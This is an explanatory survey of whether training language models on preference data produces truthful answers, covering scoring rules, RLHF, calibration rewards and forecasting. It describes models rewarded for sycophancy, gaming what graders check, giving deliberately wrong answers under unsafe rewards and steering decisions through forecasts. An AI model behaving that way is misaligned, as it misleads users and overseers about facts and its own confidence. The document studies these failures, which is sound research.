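# Whether truthful reporting emerges from training language models on preference data

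## Scoring rules, preference training and the question between them

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in several stages. One stage uses preference data, which consists of records of which of two or more answers a human or model rater judged better. Users mostly want the answers to be true, but preference data doesn't record whether an answer is true.

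Since 1950, statisticians and economists have developed proper scoring rules, which pay a forecaster more, on average, for stating a real belief than for stating anything else. Preference training instead gives a language model a numerical reward learned from people's choices, and researchers disagree about how much of the scoring-rule result still applies.

### Paying a forecaster for the truth

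A scoring rule takes a stated probability and what then happened, and returns a payment. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's rule is quadratic. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let q be the stated chance of rain. In the form that Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, give it, the payment is

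1 − (y − q)²

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports 0.7 is paid 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it rains and 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 if it stays dry. The expected payment is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 0.5 would earn 0.75 in either case, and reporting 1.0 would earn 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, for an expected payment of 0.70. In general, reporting q when the belief is p lowers the expected payment by (q − p)², so the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting p.

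*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the quadratic rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

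A sensible-looking rule can easily fail to reward honesty. Suppose the payment is q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. The forecaster with a belief of 0.7 then averages 0.58 for reporting it honestly and 0.70 for claiming certainty of rain. Gneiting and Raftery say this linear score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". They also describe a rule that pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, since every report above 0.5 earns the same.

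| Stated chance of rain (real belief 0.7) | Quadratic payment | Linear payment | Payment for calling the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear payment also appears in the training of language models, where a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks the right option with probability q, its expected reward is q. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a decision model trained by reinforcement learning, points out that this reward is largest when all the probability is on one option, so it trains the model to answer correctly but not to give accurate probabilities.

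Geometry explains why some scoring rules reward honesty. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's average payment, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is a convex curve that falls from 1 at either end, where the forecaster is certain, to 0.75 in the middle. The average payment for any fixed report, plotted the same way, is a straight line that touches the curve at that report. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 therefore averages 0.79 by reporting 0.7, 0.75 by reporting 0.5, and 0.70 by reporting 1.0. Lines that touch a convex curve in this way never rise above it, so no report has a higher average payment than the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, technical conditions aside, every proper rule has a convex curve of this kind and every convex curve yields a proper rule.

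Game theorists call a strategy dominant when it does best whatever the other players do. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents scoring as a game in which the forecaster quotes a distribution and Nature then reveals the outcome. The outcome does not depend on the quote, and no other player affects the score. Honest reporting is therefore dominant in the sense that the forecaster does not need to consider whether anyone else is honest.

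An equilibrium is a weaker guarantee. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) defines an equilibrium as a set of reports in which each agent's report maximises its own expected score, given the others' reports. Suppose a company pays two raters a dollar each whenever their verdicts agree. If one reports honestly, and the two usually hold the same opinion, the other does best to report honestly too. If one approves everything, the other does best to approve everything as well. Both honest reporting and blanket approval are therefore equilibria under this scheme.

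Even with a single forecaster, truthful reporting is dominant only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Hudson imagines a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients would die 90% of the time without that care and 20% of the time with it. For them, the best-scoring prediction under a strictly proper scoring rule is exactly 70%, even though their chance of dying would then be 90%. This is the closest a prediction can get to 90% without triggering the care, and any higher prediction would be even less accurate because the care would reduce their chance of dying to 20%.

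### Training on preferences

Many of the answers people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a later event, as a rain forecast can. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts an apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises saying "you were busy" and letting the professor deal with it. Most people can say which answer is better, even though they can't look up which is correct.

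The standard method for using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable solutions.

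Some early projects had raters compare two answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the training step still keeps only which answer the rater preferred.

To get from wins to numbers, developers assume a formula, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

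P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

How often raters prefer answer A depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the raters split evenly. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88%. Zeng and colleagues explain the formula as a model of noisy choice, in which the rater perceives each answer's worth plus a random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Earlier researchers used models of this kind to study how people tell similar stimuli apart and how commuters choose between ways to travel.

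The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. In training, it scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the two scores into a probability that the preferred answer would win. The penalty, known as the log loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower.

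The last step trains the language model itself, or the "policy" in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers do not let this run freely. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

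The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the total is 1. A small β therefore means strong optimisation pressure. (Some authors write β for the inverse of this quantity, in which case a large β means strong pressure.)

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution can be inverted, so that a policy's probabilities, compared with the starting model's, imply a reward for every answer. Their method, direct preference optimisation, puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

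### The reward model as a forecaster

Preference training already uses a strictly proper scoring rule, because the log loss used to fit a reward model is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign changed. The reward model forecasts a rater's choice, and the rule scores that forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that if a model is fitted using such a score, the average penalty is lowest exactly when the model's distribution equals the distribution that produced the data. Training therefore pushes the reward model to report accurately what raters prefer.

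Raters may prefer a false answer. Suppose a user asks whether people use only ten per cent of their brains. Answer A enthusiastically says yes, and answer B explains that this is a myth. If 70 out of 100 raters pick A, the log loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 0.7 chance of winning, which means scoring A 0.85 higher than B. Training would correct a reward model that scored B higher, because the scoring rule measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, not whether the answers are true.

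The same is true of the earlier stages. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, also minimises a log loss, and the event it predicts is the next piece of text. A model that does this well predicts what people write, including their misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, uses the same loss. Wu and Hartline mention that, as a side effect, "I don't know" scores lower than an incorrect answer because it rarely appears in the data. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Preference training is supposed to keep the model from repeating such misconceptions, but it too works by predicting human behaviour.

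The claim that reward models report preferences accurately needs two qualifications. The first is that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong formula. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the formula cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developers happened to sample for comparison, as well as on the raters' preferences.

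The other is that only the reward model is trained with a proper score, not the policy in the last step. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with its own probabilities as the weights, so it has the same form as the linear payment. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. The penalty makes the policy less extreme, but the resulting probabilities still don't measure belief. Suppose the starting model gives the ten-per-cent myth 20% of the time and the correction 80%. With the score gap of 0.85, the best policy gives the myth 37% of the time when β = 1 and 88% of the time when β = 0.25. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that the myth is true, or matches the 70% of raters who liked it. How often a trained model gives an answer is therefore poor evidence of how confident it is.

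### Truthful, honest and calibrated answers

Everyday speech conflates several properties that training can produce separately. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formally defines two of them. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the model believes is most probable, even if that value is wrong.

The running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. Suppose it is windy, but the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. A model that says "windy" is truthful, even if it is only repeating what it expects the questioner to want. A model that trusts the gauge and says "no wind" is honest but wrong. A model is neither truthful nor honest if it has learned about the fault and inferred from the other readings that it is probably windy, but still says "no wind" because its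 graders look only at the gauge.

Honesty in this sense presupposes that a model has something like beliefs. Friedl and colleagues represent these as a causal model of the world inside the system, and they accept that developers may have no way to read it. They also prove that in suitable environments, where the model is in a position to guess correctly, its best guesses are always right above some level of capability, so its honest and truthful policies are the same. For weaker models, or questions the evidence doesn't settle, honesty is a more reasonable demand than truthfulness, because a model can report its best guess even when it can't know the answer.

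Calibration concerns stated confidence and can only be measured over many answers. If a model says it is "70% sure" of a hundred claims and about seventy are true, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration is valuable but limited, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated.

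Given these distinctions, the reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one fails to elicit probabilities but works well for eliciting a single answer, because the model has the best chance of earning the 1 if it gives the answer it thinks most probable. The reward therefore encourages honesty in Friedl and colleagues' sense but not calibration.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The scoring-rule result relies on four conditions: the payment rule is fixed, the reporter knows the rule, the payment depends on the true outcome, and the reporter maximises only the expected payment. Together, these can be called the known-reward assumption. Preference training puts each condition in doubt, some more than others.

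The first condition holds only in part. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment sets the reward, whereas in RLHF, as Lambert points out, developers learn the reward from people and control it. Developers can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model between rounds, and human preferences drift in the meantime. But the reward model usually stays fixed within one round of optimisation.

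The second condition, that the agent knows the scoring rule, clearly does not hold. The policy is never shown a formula. It receives numerical rewards for answers it has already given and can learn about the rule only from those rewards. It is less clear how much this matters, because training can push a policy towards high-reward answers whether or not the policy represents the rule. It would matter a good deal for a model that had inferred what the grader rewards and acted on that inference in situations the training never covered.

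The third fails outright. Lambert writes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts preference training with training in which a unit test or a proof checker sets the reward. A checker that rewards wrong answers is badly specified, but a preference reward that does so may accurately record what the raters favoured. Replacing the human rater with a language model does not solve this problem. According to *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), evaluations by such models often agree closely with human judgement but carry no provable guarantee of truthfulness.

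The fourth fails by design, since the objective has a second term that penalises moving away from the starting model, and other stages of training also change the same policy. The word "maximises" also may not apply to a trained network. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) observes that classical scoring rules implicitly assume an expert who maximises expected utility.

The missing outcome is the most serious of these failures, because it would remain if the others were repaired. A policy that knew a fixed reward perfectly and cared for nothing else would still be maximising the approval of raters. Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what to expect:

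- Truth pays once developers put the outcome back, either by adding a proper score to a correctness reward, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does, or by training on scored forecasts of real events, as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.
- Preference training pays for agreement and confidence wherever raters favour them, and Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions under which optimisation then makes a model more sycophantic, that is, readier to endorse a user's false belief.
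- Honesty can earn a reward without an answer key if the payment compares each report with other reports, the approach of *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), although honesty is then an equilibrium and no longer dominant.
- Feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty however good it is, because, as Friedl and colleagues prove, a model that answers with what its evaluator would judge true can look the same throughout training as one that reports its own beliefs.

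## The case that truth pays when answers are checked against outcomes

If developers checked answers against outcomes, they could base the reward on whether an answer was true rather than whether a rater liked it. Much of the scoring-rule result would then hold again, and part of it would hold even without a scoring rule.

### Why rewarding truth rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues make the argument with the example of a football referee ruling on offsides. The referee relies on linesmen whose signals are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video review checks every call, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. Since the referee can't tell which signals are wrong, he earns the most by following the linesmen every time. All his calls will then be honest, even though about one in a hundred will be wrong.

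A language model that earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one is in the same position, because the honest answer has the best chance of earning the 1. To set up this reward, developers only have to check answers against the facts, not read the model's beliefs.

A second referee in the football example wrongly suspects that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their signals, which are always right, and sincerely makes bad calls. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, which is why honest and truthful policies eventually coincide on questions that the evidence settles. The proof relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system that performs almost optimally across many variations of an environment must have an accurate causal model of it. As a system approaches optimal performance, the probability it gives to the true answer approaches 1. Once that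 probability passes one half, no other answer can be more probable, so the system's best guess is true.

The checking doesn't have to be perfect either. If a checker reverses its verdict at random 10% of the time, an answer with probability p of being true earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p on average. That still rises with p, so the best guess is still the best answer. Predictable mistakes do more harm. If a code reviewer always misses a certain kind of bug, a model that has learned this earns more by calling the buggy code correct. (Friedl and colleagues also prove that even flawless checking during training can't guarantee honesty afterwards, which is a separate objection.)

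### From a best guess to a probability

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model gives the same answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure. The reward also discourages "I don't know", which always scores zero, while even a wild guess might score something.

One fix is to reward abstaining more than answering wrongly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is better whenever p is below one half. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on factual questions with retrieved documents. After training with a plain right-or-wrong reward, it answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. After training with the three-way reward,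 it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, about half as many errors.

The size of the penalty sets the threshold. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Each such quiz shows only whether the model's belief is above or below t.

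In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that adding up the scores from these quizzes over all thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. Stating a confidence of c means entering every quiz with a threshold below c and skipping the rest. For a model that is 70% sure, the expected score is positive on quizzes with thresholds below 0.7 and negative on those above, so it does best to state 0.7. The quizzes can be weighted freely. If the quiz with threshold t gets weight 2(1 − t), the total score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

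### Keeping the likeliest answer optimal

That total is also the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which reaches it by another route. The method there is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second is Brier's quadratic rule written as a penalty.

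It isn't obvious that this is safe. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and have a perfect Brier term. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The correctness term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best to state q = p, as under the Brier rule alone. The average penalty is then

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

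and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model earns the most by giving the answer it thinks likeliest and stating its real confidence.

Some other combinations of terms lack this property. The table gives the expected reward of an answer for a model that states its confidence honestly.

| Chance the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Brier alone | Correctness plus log score |
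|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With the Brier term alone, an answer certain to be wrong, given at confidence 0, scores higher than any answer the model is unsure of. Adding a correctness reward to the log score only partly solves this problem. An answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 scores 0. Tan and colleagues put the break-even probability of being right at about 0.648. Below that, a model that maximised this reward would give a deliberately wrong answer.

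*Beyond Binary Rewards* gives the general condition, which is that at every stated confidence, the penalty after a right answer can exceed the penalty after a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being correct. Under the Brier rule, this difference is at most 1, at confidence 0, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under the log score, it grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. In practice, developers can rule out confidences very close to 0 and shrink the log score relative to the bonus. Tan and colleagues tried a log score about a fifth of the usual size and saw no sign of the problem.

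They did see it with the unsafe rewards. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and they trained it on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. With correctness plus the full log score, the result depended on the questions. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs missing, accuracy was 20% on the easy questions and 2% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. With correctness plus Brier, it was 63% and 20%. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. That is not really a lie, but it withholds a best guess that would often have been right.

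The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Under the full log reward, accuracy on one mathematics dataset fell from between 39% and 53% to zero, as the theory predicts for a model that is mostly below the break-even point. On the hard questions in another, accuracy started lower, at 32%, but fell only to 27%.

### Does calibration improve in practice?

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR on Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so uncertainty was often justified.

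The standard way to measure calibration is to sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. An error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average. "Elsewhere" in the table is an average over six other question sets, including mathematics, trivia and graduate-level science.

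| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, the model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reached a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and the two methods had almost the same accuracy.

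The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the researchers asked the correctness-trained model for its confidence only after training. But the prompt explains little of the difference. When they also asked that model to analyse its uncertainty first, its error on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

A stronger baseline is a second model of the same size, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. On mathematics it matched RLCR's 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the advantage of RLCR is that the model reports the estimate itself, not that the estimate is much better than a separate model's.

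An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When asked the same question several times, the trained model sometimes gave conflicting answers with confidences that added up to more than 1. The model also learned to estimate whether the checker would mark its answer correct, which is not quite the same as whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, a program compared the answer with the key character by character, so an honest confidence is the chance of matching the key's wording, which is a bit lower than the chance of being right.

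Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did use a log score, with no reward for correctness. The model first wrote an answer, which training then held fixed as part of the question, and next stated its confidence. Because the reward applied only to that confidence, the model could not get a better score by giving a bad answer, as the reasoning above would otherwise predict. They also kept the stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, where the log score can be infinite.

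On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Calibration also improved on medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not on a set of common-sense questions, where it went from 0.282 to 0.293. Even there, the model's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The method can't teach the model to answer more accurately.

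### Same incentive, different forecasters

Under a proper scoring rule, a model's expected score is highest when it reports what it believes. Proper rules differ in how much they penalize other reports, and this difference seems to affect training.

Turtel and colleagues tested the point on real events. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news, such as whether a US inflation report would show prices up by at least 4% over the year. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and its reward depended on what happened later. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model because it would have made the model trade forecast quality for staying close to that starting point. They trained the model once with each of five strictly proper scoring rules and kept everything else the same.

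On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.110. Training with the log score reduced it to 0.043, and training with the Brier score reduced it to 0.057. Two other scoring rules gave errors of 0.045 and 0.054. The fifth rule, Beta(8,8), gave 0.095, hardly better than no training.

Beta(8,8) penalizes errors most heavily near 50%. By its formula, the penalty for a small error around 10% is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the same error around 50%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many of the honest forecasts were presumably low, in a range where good and bad forecasts get nearly the same score under this rule. That may be why the model learned so little from it, although Turtel and colleagues don't test this explanation.

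Small differences between the scoring rules are less reliable. Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier training three more times each. The log score gave a lower average error, 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run had a slightly higher error than the best Brier run. They ran the training only once for each of the other three rules.

The training algorithm can also change the incentive, even if the scoring rule stays the same. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which forecast is rewarded most. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's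 forecasts cluster around 70%. Under the Brier rule, the forecasts' scores differ more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, so the division shrinks the training updates more when it doesn't happen. By their formula, training with large groups then pushes the forecasts towards 84%.

Ye and colleagues therefore dropped the division, as Turtel and colleagues had, and trained an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates. Its Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Restoring the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the agent's top choice was right.

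### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence

A scheme can also treat overstatement and understatement differently while still rewarding honesty the most. Tan and colleagues order a family of such schemes from those that penalize overconfidence lightly to those that penalize underconfidence lightly. One can use their formulas to calculate the expected reward a model loses by misreporting its confidence when its real chance of being right is 0.7.

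| Reward scheme | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't correct the overconfidence that models usually start with. Overconfidence-1000 is strictly proper, but its penalties are about a tenth the size of the Brier penalties, and they are slightly smaller for overstating confidence than for understating it. The hybrid scheme penalizes overstating nearly three times as heavily as understating.

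The trained models' calibration mostly ranked as expected from their penalties. On mathematics problems, the model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident, the one trained with Overconfidence-1000 was slightly less so, and those trained with the Brier or hybrid scheme were well calibrated. The order was similar for other datasets and models, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers. However, on the harder mathematics dataset, accuracy on easy questions was 33% under the hybrid and 53% under the correctness reward, although in theory the hybrid gives models no incentive to answer badly.

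So the theorem is a weaker guide to design than it looks. Strict propriety rules out rewards that favor lying, but it does not determine whether a finite amount of training will make a model report honestly, or in which direction the model will err if it falls short.

### Questions without an answer key

Every experiment so far used an answer key or an event that had already resolved. Such checks are available for much of mathematics, programming, trivia and news, but not for the student's email to the professor, most advice, or a long answer that is partly right. Even within question answering, Tan and colleagues assume a single answer that is either completely correct or completely wrong.

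A judge could supply the verdicts where answers can't be checked against outcomes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could use another language model or a reward model trained on human preferences. The mathematics would still hold, but the model would learn to report honestly the probability that the judge will approve its answer, much as a reward model predicts what raters will choose.

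### Predictions that change what happens

Checking answers against known outcomes doesn't ensure that truthful answers score best if the answers affect those outcomes. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on when honest and truthful policies coincide assumes that answers affect nothing except the reward. That assumption fails in Hudson's hospital example, where a forecast decides who gets extra care and the best-scoring forecast is false.

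The forecasting experiments avoid this problem because they train on past events, which no forecast can influence. Hudson says the problem could return if a model trained on history carries its habits into a setting where people act on its forecasts, or if competition between companies favours forecasters whose predictions tend to come true.

The natural fix is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action and take the action with the best forecast, but this creates a new reason to lie. Hudson shows this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The forecaster receives the log score on whichever action the decision-maker takes. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims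 that A has only a 20% chance but forecasts B honestly, the decision-maker takes B, and the expected score is −0.56. The lie raises the expected score because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. For each action, the decision-maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster again claims 20% for A while the other honestly says 50%, the decision-maker still takes A. The liar's forecast scores −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 and the honest forecaster gains 0.22. Exaggerating B's chances also lowers a forecaster's reward, because the decision-maker then takes B and the exaggerated forecast scores worse than the honest one. Steering the choice towards the more predictable action gains nothing, because it raises both forecasters' scores equally and the subtraction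 cancels the increase.

Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scheme, and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to create them deliberately.

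The evidence that a zero-sum reward works in training comes from a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models rewarded only for their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts across all the actions got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under the zero-sum reward, the forecasts and the results both kept improving, and the reward could also undo steering a model had already learned.

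The proofs assume that both forecasters have the true probabilities, which real models won't. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and the scheme gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. It still needs someone to observe the outcome of the action taken.

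## The case that preference training pays for agreement and confidence

When nobody can check the outcome, a reward model can learn only from raters' choices, and raters may prefer an answer because it agrees with the user or sounds confident. Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preference for agreement makes a trained model more sycophantic, and by how much. A short calculation does the same for their preference for confidence.

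### How 60% becomes 88%

In one of their test questions, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes, which is wrong. Suppose a model can give only two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake, and starts out giving each half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a higher reward than the correction by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

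The best policy again reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards, but Shapira and colleagues use β for the pressure itself, so each answer's weight is exp(β × reward). Only the gap in rewards matters, so the correction's reward can be set to 0, which gives it a weight of 1. The agreeing answer then has a weight of 1.5 at β = 1 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 at β = 5.

| Pressure β | Agreement: even start, 60% of raters favour it | Agreement: 1% start, 60% of raters favour it | Agreement: even start, 40% of raters favour it |
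|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% | 2% |

If the model starts out agreeing half the time, then at β = 1 it agrees exactly as often as the raters chose agreement. At β = 5 it agrees 88% of the time, although the raters' opinions haven't changed and the reward model recorded them accurately. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of the 0.405 gap more precise.

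### Which behaviours grow

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version that covers any behaviour and any number of answers:

change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

The covariance and the average are calculated over the starting model's answers. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. In the muscle example, the average weight is (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25. The average of agreement times weight is 0.75, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.125. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.125/1.25 = 0.10, the ten-point rise from 50% to 60%.

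The formula doesn't depend on why agreeing answers score well. If raters liked warm answers, and the model's warm answers agreed with the user more often, training would increase agreement even if no rater cared about it.

With only two kinds of answer, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model agrees with the user's mistake. This factor is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is not affected. However, this protection weakens as β increases. In the table, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches only 1.5% at β = 1, but 37% at β = 10.

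Under weak pressure, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the formula becomes much simpler:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

The reward tilt is the average reward of answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. If the tilt is positive, a small amount of optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. With one answer of each kind, the tilt is the reward gap between them, 0.405.

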